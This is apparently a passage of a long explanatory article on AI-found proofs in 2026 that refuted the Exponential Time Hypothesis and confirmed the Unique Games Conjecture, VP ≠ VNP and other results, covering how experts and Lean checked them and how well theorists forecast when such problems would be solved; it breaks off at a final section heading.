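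OpenAI gave its proof to Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams before publishing it. Geekweek reports that the three spent ten days making it more readable. In an open letter, they wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all of its raw data. According to Enter.co, the company agreed to release the data and to pay for a conference. According to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, Williams said that the three had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would not be paid. In the letter, they also asked who should see AI results early, how to credit the people who check and explain them, and how to support students.

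The arrangement was contentious. The day before the announcement, AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who receives their results. It warned of unequal access, biased selection and companies gaining credibility from the people they choose. OpenAI prompted the panel's creation, but the panel is independent of the company.

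Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have much preferred a human to disprove ETH, because a human could explain the thinking behind the proof (The Standard, 2026). He expected AI to take over much of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least until the following year.

The three reviewers don't seem to have published a verdict by early December. Some authors were still cautious in November. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), for example, says only that the two companies "claim to refute" ETH.

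Other researchers have meanwhile supplied stronger evidence than a verdict would. On 28 November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem and work out details, but say that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. A specialist can read the proof closely in a few days. ETH could still be true only if there were errors in the two companies' different algorithms, in both Lean encodings and in this short proof.

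### Why is there no practical gain?

Anthropic's paper says that its algorithm beats trying every setting only when log m is above 8,000, where m is the number of clauses. That means more than 2^8,000 clauses, or about 10^2,400, whereas the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Majdoddin worked out when the algorithms would overtake the best earlier ones:

| Algorithm | Formulas | Break-even point |
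|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | as many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |
| OpenAI's (version in an appendix) | as many clauses as variables | about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |

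The figure of more than 10^10,000 variables reported in the press probably comes from the first row, since 2^33,858 is about 10^10,192. That figure applies only to formulas with as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT in general, the break-even point has more than 600 billion digits.

Majdoddin wrote the preprint with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. These figures count only the main term of each running time, so the true break-even points are higher. Another researcher, Tulsyan, independently calculated the same figure of 2^33,858.

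The numbers are so large because the algorithm has to reduce the exponent from S to roughly S/10,000 to beat other algorithms on general 3-SAT. The recursion gives an exponent of S/√(log₂ K), where K is the number of groups, so √(log₂ K) must be about 10,000 and log₂ K about 100 million. K would then have about 30 million digits, before counting the constants in the recursion.

Majdoddin proves that no algorithm that works through a grid of groups, as Anthropic's does, can reduce the exponent below S/log₂ K. On general 3-SAT, such an algorithm has no speed advantage below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants, so a usable algorithm would need a new idea rather than better engineering.

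Impagliazzo said that the result is no threat to security at present, though extensions of it might one day call for stronger encryption.

### What fell with ETH?

Besides SETH, the algorithms refuted a hypothesis about sparse Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula with few clauses per variable. Vertex cover and independent set now have subexponential algorithms, because they can be translated into 3-SAT using a number of variables proportional to the number of vertices.

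The new running time doesn't help with some similar problems. *Monotone Local Search* explains that if the chosen points must form a connected network, the natural translation needs about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent becomes about n√(log n) log log n, which is worse than n.

Most lower bounds that rested on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The October algorithms don't contradict SH, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

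Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT with n variables, which Aaronson and others had suggested within days of the announcements. If a translation from 3-SAT turns an instance of size s into one of size about s^b, SH rules out algorithms that solve the translated problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps on inputs of size N. In the table, o(n) means an exponent whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows.

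| Problem | Time ruled out by ETH | Time ruled out by SH |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through every point of a planar network | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Travelling salesman with n points in three-dimensional space | 2^(o(n^(2/3))) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| Clique with one point from each row of a k × k grid | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

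The loss is usually small. For a planar network of a million points and ε = 0.01, the exponent drops from about 1,000 to about 870. The loss is larger in the last row, where trying every choice in a 1,000 × 1,000 grid takes about 2^10,000 steps. ETH implied that this was close to the best possible, but SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^1,000 steps.

SH is a weaker claim than ETH and therefore safer, but it rests on the same kind of evidence, which is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. Brunner and colleagues already list hypotheses to use instead if SH also fails.

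### Which neighbouring conjectures still stand?

Theorists who study problems in P rely on similar conjectures about exact running times. ETH's failure doesn't refute any of the conjectures in this table, but other algorithms refuted three of them within weeks.

| Conjecture | Claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps | Refuted |
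| All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) | Finding the distance between every two of n points takes about n³ steps | Refuted |
| Hyperclique | If links join three or more points, finding k fully linked points among n takes about n^k steps | Refuted |
| Orthogonal vectors | Finding two rows of bits, one from each of two lists of n, with no 1 in the same position takes about n² steps | Open |
| SAT with clauses of any width | No algorithm takes 2^((1−ε)n) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of clauses | Open |

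Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, credit Anthropic with finding the 3SUM and APSP algorithms that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reported in October. The 3SUM algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constants. Chan and colleagues then found a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain in full. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, notes that the old translations from 3SUM remain correct but no longer count as evidence that a problem is hard.

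Fischer refuted the hyperclique conjecture in November in a long chat with ChatGPT, and Claude then refined the result. Given n points and a set of links that each join three of them, his algorithm finds four points of which every three are linked. It takes about n^3.99999 steps instead of n^4. Theorists had already proved that no algebraic method that combines the data in one fixed order could beat n^4. The new algorithm gets around this limit by using different orders for different terms, much as Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm does.

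The orthogonal vectors conjecture lost its main support when SETH was refuted. SETH implied the conjecture through a reduction that splits the n variables of a formula into two halves and makes a list of rows for each half. Each row represents one of the 2^(n/2) settings of that half and has one bit per clause, 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if not. Two rows, one from each list, give a solution exactly when no position has a 1 in both. Each list has N = 2^(n/2) rows, so an algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every clause width, which SETH ruled out.

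This reasoning doesn't work backwards. Two lists of a million arbitrary rows need not come from any formula with 40 variables, so a fast algorithm for SAT doesn't find orthogonal rows quickly. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique*, describes the conjecture as still open and says the best known algorithm saves less as the rows get longer. He also proves that circuits of any fixed depth, which are a weak type of circuit, need nearly N² gates for rows somewhat longer than log N bits.

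The only part of SETH that remains is the conjecture about SAT with clauses of any width. The October algorithms need a fixed clause width, and no suitable sparsification lemma exists when the width isn't fixed. If this conjecture is true, orthogonal vectors is still hard when the rows are long, by the half-and-half argument above.

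## Which believed conjectures did the AI-written proofs of 2026 confirm?

Some of the AI-written proofs of late 2026 were of conjectures that theorists had hoped were true. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) on 6 October, and on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Most theorists had already believed that VP ≠ VNP, but theorists had disagreed about the UGC for years.

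### What does the Unique Games Conjecture claim?

Suppose x, y and z are whole numbers modulo 5, so that counting starts again from 0 after 4, and take these equations:

x − y = 1, y − z = 2, x − z = 4.

Adding the first two gives x − z = 3, so no values satisfy all three, but x = 3, y = 2 and z = 0 satisfy two of them. A unique game is a long list of such equations, and the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. It is called "unique" because each number in an equation determines the other.

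Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Moshkovitz's statement of it. Given equations modulo p, 99% of which can be satisfied at once, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1%, if p is a large enough constant. Random values satisfy one equation in p on average, so the task can be hard only if p is above 100.

If some values satisfy every equation, we can find them easily by trying each of the p values for one unknown and using the equations to work out the others one after another. But a few wrong equations ruin this method. If 1% of the equations are wrong, scattered at random, a chain of 69 equations has a 50% chance of containing a wrong one.

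The conjecture is about equations with a unique answer because theorists had already proved the version without that restriction. According to the survey *Hardness of Approximation*, the same claim holds if the equations can have any degree, such as y = x² modulo 5, where y = 4 allows both x = 2 and x = 3.

Many optimisation problems have simple algorithms that nobody has managed to improve, and the UGC would explain why. One example is vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method is to keep finding links with neither end chosen and choosing both ends. Any solution must include at least one end of each of these links, and the links have no points in common, so the method chooses at most twice as many points as necessary. If the UGC is true, guaranteeing at most 1.99 times as many is NP-hard. Without assuming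 the UGC, theorists had proved NP-hardness only for factors below about 1.41.

The UGC also implies that the 0.878 guarantee for maximum cut is the best possible. Maximum cut is a unique game modulo 2. If we label the points in one group 0 and those in the other 1, a link runs between the groups exactly when the labels at its ends differ by 1.

### Why did theorists disagree about it?

Nobody seems to have polled theorists on the UGC. Kumar (2015) wrote in a personal blog post, *Unique games conjecture*, that academics seemed evenly divided on it, unlike on P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture but many of her colleagues did. These are impressions, but the research gave both sides evidence to cite.

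The evidence against the UGC came from algorithms. In *unique games a three act play*, Lipton (2010) described a series of results that had been "chipping away" at it. A unique game can be represented as a network, with the unknowns as points and the equations as links. Several researchers had shown that unique games are easy when the network is an expander, meaning that every group of points has many links to the rest, so hard cases could exist only in networks with poorly connected parts.

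Later in 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm that works on every network. It takes about 2^(m^δ) steps for m unknowns, and δ shrinks towards 0 as the share of equations that can be satisfied at once approaches 100%. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a translation turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a unique game with n^b unknowns. The algorithm would then solve the formula in about 2^(n^(0.1b)) steps, so b must be at least 10 unless 3-SAT is far easier than believed. Moshkovitz and Ran Raz had found translations with b barely above 1 for similar approximation problems, so unique games would be an odd exception if the UGC was true.

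The algorithm also constrains OpenAI's proof. Even the October algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than 2^(n^0.9), so a correct proof of the UGC must turn a 3-SAT formula into a Unique Games instance whose size is a high power of the formula's size. Otherwise, the proof and the algorithm together would solve 3-SAT much faster than the October algorithms do.

The best evidence for the UGC came in January 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker statement, the 2-to-2 theorem. In a 2-to-2 game, each value of one unknown allows two values of the other, as in "x − y is 1 or 2". We can turn this into a unique game by replacing each condition with "x − y = 1" or "x − y = 2" at random. Values that satisfied every condition then satisfy about half of the equations. The theorem shows that it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy 1% of the equations, even when some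 values satisfy about half. The UGC is the same claim with 99% in place of half. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) called the theorem halfway to a proof of the UGC and the first tangible progress since 2002.

### How well have experts checked OpenAI's proof?

OpenAI published the proof with a Lean certificate, as one of 372 results from about 4,000 problems it gave to an internal model. On the first night, Moshkovitz texted Aaronson that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. The paper also cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

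A proof of the UGC has to translate 3-SAT formulas into unique games. Such translations usually encode each value as a long string of bits and compare pairs of those bits. Each comparison becomes an equation with two unknowns. The most common code, the long code, stores the answer to every possible yes/no question about the value. For a 10-bit value, that is 2^1,024 answers, or about 10^308. The Hadamard code stores only the 1,024 answers to questions of the form "is the number of 1s in these positions odd?"

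A noise test checks that a string really is a code by picking a question, changing it slightly and comparing the two answers. Suppose the test alters each part of a question with a probability of 1%. In the long code, the two answers agree 99% of the time. In the Hadamard code, if the encoded value contains a hundred 1s, they agree only about 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The plain Hadamard code therefore works poorly with this test, but Moshkovitz describes the innovation in OpenAI's proof as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test".

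By the end of October she had studied the proof closely with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others, and had given two talks on it in Berkeley. She still called her next talk "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)", but Aaronson mentions no gap in the proof. Khot proposed the conjecture, and Minzer and Håstad proved major results in the area, so they would probably have noticed if OpenAI had proved a different statement.

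Moshkovitz also pointed out that OpenAI had published direct proofs of the UGC's main consequences, for maximum cut and for constraint problems in general. If those proofs are correct, the algorithms and hardness results for maximum cut now match at an approximation ratio of 0.878, whether or not the UGC holds. That would fix one weak point in Aaronson's "electric fence" argument for P ≠ NP.

The UGC is only the claim that unique games are as hard as 3-SAT, which could be true even if P = NP and both were easy. To prove it, OpenAI's model had to find a clever translation from 3-SAT to unique games, which is a kind of algorithm. It did not have to show that any problem lacks a fast algorithm. Confirming the UGC was therefore broadly the same kind of work as refuting ETH, which the same model also did.

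In *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch listed his four favourite hardness assumptions: the Unique Games Conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the conjectures about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. He scored himself "1-for-4".

### What is the difference between VP and VNP?

A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger matrices, both combine all the products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. A 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

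People calculate determinants with a shortcut instead of adding up all the products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. For a 13 × 13 matrix this takes around 1,500 arithmetic operations.

The shortcut fails for the permanent. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2 and permanent 10. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the second row becomes (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent is now −2 as well.

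Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that algebraic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute, and VNP contains VP and also the permanent. Valiant showed that every polynomial in a VNP family can be written as the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size, so VP = VNP exactly if the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

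### How strong are the new lower bounds?

Until 2026, theorists could prove little about circuits that compute the permanent of an n×n matrix. In August, Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was excited about a bound of roughly n² log log n operations, only slightly more than the roughly n² needed to read the matrix's entries. The proofs in November gave much stronger bounds. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof shows a circuit needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates, and OpenAI's shows it needs at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)).

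The expression exp((ln n)^(4/3)) equals n raised to the power (ln n)^(1/3). That exponent grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the expression eventually exceeds every polynomial. The table uses natural logarithms and omits the constants hidden in the Ω.

| Bound | Gates for n = 1,000 | Exceeds n^10 once n is about |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 lower bound, n² log log n | 1.9 million | never |
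| OpenAI's lower bound | 73,000 | 10^4,343 |
| Anthropic's lower bound | 520,000 | 10^434 |
| Best known circuits, about 2^n | 10^301 | 59 |

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, both November bounds are smaller than one million, the number of entries the circuit has to read. The proofs settle Valiant's question, which is about what happens as n grows without limit, but their bounds are far below the roughly 2^n that most theorists expect.

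Anthropic published its paper about six hours before OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long, lists Claude as the only author and comes with some 73,000 lines of Lean. The paper covers the permanent and a polynomial that adds up the round trips through a network. Its bound for the second polynomial holds in every number system, including those where 1 + 1 = 0 and the permanent is easy to compute.

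According to Aaronson, both proofs have a difficult "compression" step before the final diagonalization. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack the related question of how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal a given permanent. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is the determinant of the same matrix with b changed to −b. A 3 × 3 permanent needs a 7 × 7 determinant. In October OpenAI proved that the size needed for an n × n permanent must grow at least as fast as n³, and the November results show that it must grow faster than any polynomial.

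### Is VP ≠ VNP evidence for P ≠ NP?

The proof that VP ≠ VNP is weak evidence that P ≠ NP. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved that if some problem in NP lacks small circuits, then VP ≠ VNP. For ordinary numbers his proof assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, for which Anthropic also released a proof in November. VP ≠ VNP therefore followed from the standard beliefs about NP. A disproof would have been strong evidence against those beliefs, but nearly everyone already expected VP ≠ VNP to be true.

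Even if algebraic circuits can't calculate permanents efficiently, an ordinary program might still do so quickly. A program can look at the individual digits of the entries, which an algebraic circuit can't do, and nobody has proved that this doesn't help.

The proofs may be better evidence of how soon someone will settle P versus NP. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (Basu and Sabin 2026, *AI's assault on the impossible*). According to RBC-Ukraine, Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the results could bring researchers closer, but that P versus NP will probably need new approaches. Fortnow was more pessimistic before the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared. In June he wrote in Computational Complexity that theorists didn't have "a viable approach", and in early November he still thought AI would not find the necessary techniques by itself.

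### Confirmations that surprised nobody

The October release also included a proof that L = BPL, meaning that randomness does not help machines with logarithmic memory. Aaronson says that its truth "was never in serious doubt", although a group of researchers worked on proving it. Another paper proved that quantum circuits of constant depth cannot compute parity. That question had been open since 1999, and many of Aaronson's colleagues had been getting close to an answer.

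In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with a suitable oracle could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. OpenAI's paper proved that it can, though most complexity theorists had thought it could not.

P = BPP, which nearly all of Gasarch's experts believed, was not on the list. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove it.

### What does a Lean certificate leave for people to check?

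As with the refutation of ETH, a mathematician still has to confirm that the encoded statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

If the definition of a circuit accidentally left out negative numbers, Lean could accept a valid proof that the permanent needs circuits of exponential size. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir already proved this in 1982 for circuits that cannot subtract. Their result has no bearing on VP ≠ VNP, because small circuits for the determinant depend on subtraction.

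Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about this kind of mistake. He links to criticism from Peter Woit, best known as a sceptic of string theory, and from Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the written proof. That mismatch is less serious than a wrong statement, because if the encoded statement is right and Lean accepts its proof, the theorem is true even if the accompanying paper contains mistakes.

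The papers contain mistakes that no certificate would catch. Lean had checked the new theorem in an OpenAI paper on number patterns, but the paper misquoted the previous record it claimed to beat. Gasarch noticed the error and wondered what else the company had got wrong.

Complexity theory is awkward to formalise. The blog Computational Complexity describes Fortnow's attempt to formalise a classic proof that BPP lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Claude handled the probability argument fairly easily. The difficult part was proving that a Turing machine can combine strings bit by bit in polynomial time, which is so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it when he wrote the proof by hand. The UGC involves the same difficulty, because NP-hardness is defined by polynomial-time reductions. VP ≠ VNP should be easier to formalise faithfully, since it requires only polynomials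 and a count of gates.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs have had less human scrutiny than the UGC proof. According to Anthropic's repository, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." By 27 November, three independently written programs had accepted it, according to Root.cz, but nobody had publicly documented a full check by people. Extra programs protect against bugs in Lean, but they all check the same encoded statement, so they would not catch an error in the encoding. The second proof helps more because OpenAI wrote its own encoding. VP ≠ VNP would remain unproved only if both companies had made a serious mistake.

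People can check a statement much faster than a proof. OpenAI announced in October that it had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists then spent about two weeks confirming that the Lean statement matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. A similar check of the two VP ≠ VNP statements would remove most of the remaining doubt.

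Aaronson already assumes that such proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, and says that Lean certifies them to a standard well above what journals normally demand. Trusting the proofs on this basis is reasonable when deciding whether to believe VP ≠ VNP, but it does not help theorists understand the proofs or extend them to P versus NP.

### Rumours about cryptography

According to Infobae, Aaronson also wrote in November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back results that would break some current encryption. Nobody has verified this, and he stressed that the results he had in mind fell far short of the fast factoring method rumoured by others. By 28 November, Google had published a new factoring algorithm of theoretical interest only, and nobody had publicly shown a practical attack on RSA, a widely used system that relies on factoring being hard.

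## How well have theorists predicted when problems would be solved?

A theorist who expects a proof of P ≠ NP by 2050 is predicting both the answer and when somebody will prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how different these two skills are. In December 2024, 63 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave it a 92% chance of turning out true if anyone settled it by 2100, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. They seem to have been right, since an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof in November 2026. But in July 2025 the site's median date for a solution was April 2044, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2030 to 2075, according to a list beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021).

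### The dates in Gasarch's polls

Gasarch asked in all three of his polls when someone would resolve P versus NP. The table groups the answers.

| Predicted date | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2019 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2039 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 2040–2049 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 2050–2099 | 17 | 38 | 21 |
| 2100 or later | 12 | 15 | 33 |
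| "Long time" | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Don't know or no answer | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Gasarch's own total before 2100 | 62 | 81 | 84 |

The exact figures in the last two columns are unreliable. The 2012 answers total 130, though 152 people took part, and the 2019 answers total 132, though only 124 people took part.

In Gasarch's 2002 poll, 79 people guessed when P versus NP would be solved. Seventeen named a year before 2020, and all of them were wrong. They included some eminent theorists. Gasarch lists Hartmanis as guessing 2012, and Immerman and László Lovász as guessing 2017. The logician Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that someone would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure", but in 2002 he guessed 2100.

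The group as a whole did better than those 17 guesses suggest. If we read the spread of answers as a forecast, it gave a 22% chance of a solution before 2020, so the lack of one isn't surprising. The median answer was the end of the 2030s, so it's too early to say whether the typical respondent was too optimistic.

Stephen Fenner thought nobody would ever solve the problem, and he offered bets instead of a date. He would have staked $5,000 that it would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three, and the fourth runs until 2042. The shrinking stakes show that he was less confident about longer periods, which a single date could not have shown.

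In Gasarch's polls, the share of respondents who expected a solution before 2100 went from 62% in 2002 to 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The rise after 2012 amazed Gasarch, who saw little or no progress in those years. But his 2002 figure counts the 21 people who gave no answer as if they did not expect a solution by then. Among people who answered, his totals give 78%, 56% and 68%, so respondents were less hopeful in 2019 than in 2002. The experts in 2019 were less hopeful than the other respondents, though there may have been only about a dozen of them.

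Several people explained that their dates meant little. Peter Shor chose the 2050s because he thought nobody could see more than thirty years ahead, so his date meant only that he didn't expect a solution before then. Clyde Kruskal repeated his 2002 guess of 2036 "so that I can be wrong only once". Hal Gabow expected a solution by 2029 because so many smart people were working on the problem, and Gasarch asked whether the same reasoning meant that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved soon too.

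A few respondents in 2019 predicted how P versus NP would be solved. Ryan Krusinga thought that artificial mathematicians would produce a proof sooner than people expected. Oliver Friedman imagined a neural network finding a proof that people could verify step by step without any intuition for why it was true. Nobody has such a proof for P versus NP, but Friedman's prediction is a fair description of several proofs of other results from autumn 2026.

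Fortnow said in 2019 that he would always answer "50 years in the future" because he thought of the solution as a random event, equally likely in any year. Two researchers had already tested that idea against data.

### Forecasting from the age of other conjectures

In 2010, New Scientist looked at how long 18 solved conjectures had taken and estimated a 50% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, point out that the estimate used only the problem's age and prominence.

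The year passed without a solution, which is little evidence for or against a forecast of 50%. The main weakness is the sample, which leaves out every conjecture that was still open. If 100 conjectures each have a 1% chance a year of being settled, about 40 will be settled within 50 years, after 23 years on average. Anyone who studied only those 40 would expect a conjecture to last 23 years, but the true average is 100.

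Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette avoided this mistake in a 2012 paper on how long conjectures take to prove. They started with Wikipedia's list of conjectures and dropped more than a dozen with uncertain dates, which left 60 solved and 84 open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, however old it is.

The model gives a 17% chance of a solution to P versus NP in the years 2002 through 2019, not far from the 22% implied by Gasarch's first poll. Starting from the end of 2026, it gives a 21% chance of a solution before 2050 and a 52% chance before 2100.

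Hisano and Sornette doubted that their data allowed any meaningful conclusion. The number of notable conjectures had grown exponentially, which they attributed to the growing number of mathematicians, and they found too few conjectures with intermediate solution times for simple models to fit well. When they removed conjectures solved within 20 years, a solution rate of 2% a year fitted better. That rate raises the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2100 from 52% to 77%, so the estimate depends heavily on which conjectures they included.

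Their sample is also biased by which conjectures get recorded, and including open conjectures doesn't fix this. A question that somebody answers within a month rarely gets a name or a place on Wikipedia's list, and neither does an obscure one that a few specialists have failed to solve for decades. Leaving out the quickly answered questions makes conjectures look harder than they are, while leaving out the obscure ones makes them look easier.

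The constant rate is also doubtful because it treats all conjectures as equally hard. If half of them had a 10% chance of being solved each year and the other half 0.1%, then after 50 years nearly all those still open would be from the harder half, and their average chance of being solved would be about 0.15% a year. On this view, P versus NP having been open since 1971 is a reason to expect a longer wait.

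Lipton and Regan compared the model with a rule that does take age into account. If you first hear of something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of that life, in which case it will last between a third of its present age and three times that age. They dated P versus NP to a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, which made it 63 years old in 2019, so the rule gave even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. Regan had learned of the problem in 1979, when Cook's statement of it was eight years old, so by the same rule he should have been 75% sure of a solution by 2003, but none came. However, the rule assumes that people hear about problems at random moments, and students of computer science in the 1970s were bound to hear about this one early.

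A reader, Ivan Gusev, objected that both methods ignore the effect of new tools. He expected the chance of a solution to jump when a new tool arrives and then fade. The jump is supported by what happened between 6 October and 23 November 2026, when AI companies announced that they had settled the UGC, ETH, the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP. If 84 open conjectures each had an independent 1% chance of being settled per year, the chance of four or more being settled in a given two-month period would be about 1 in 70,000.

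### Forecasts that turned out too late

In 2006 Gasarch guessed that someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In 2016 he guessed by 2026, and in January 2026 he guessed by 2046. OpenAI released its proof that October. Gasarch scored the last guess as "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. A prediction of the form "by 2046" can fail only if the solution comes late, so a forecaster who always chose distant dates could be right every time without being informative.

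Forecasters had already moved their dates for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis considerably earlier before the announcement. The Metaculus median had fallen from 2044 to about 2035 by mid-November 2026. Manifold's play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 75% for "no proof" in February, though it had only 16 traders and required publication in a prestigious journal. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt accepted an even bet that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he lost $200.

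Specialists predicted no better than the crowd. In May 2026, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* quoted the MIT number theorist Andrew Sutherland as saying that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. In mid-October, after OpenAI released hundreds of results, Terence Tao still thought that a proof needed something beyond current AI, and guessed "maybe 2050". In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) called the announcement five weeks later a huge surprise, even given the October results.

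Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hours later, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, and its president said that assessment takes time, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the 17 million lines of Lean through several checking programs, and that nobody was surprised that the hypothesis is true.

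The same article shows that outsiders forecast dates badly partly because they can't see private work. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Nobody has finished checking it, but anyone who knew of it had a reason to expect a proof sooner. Most forecasters could see neither his work nor Alpöge's. Failed attempts are often private too, and knowing about them would lead forecasters to expect a proof later.

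Forecasts about AI were also too late. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which concerns the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may stay open for some time.

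Lipton and Regan wondered whether a conjecture takes longer to settle when opinion is evenly divided. The cases from 2026 show no sign of this. Theorists disagreed about the UGC, which stayed open for 24 years, and mostly agreed about VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open for 47 and 167 years.

### Is a solution to P versus NP near?

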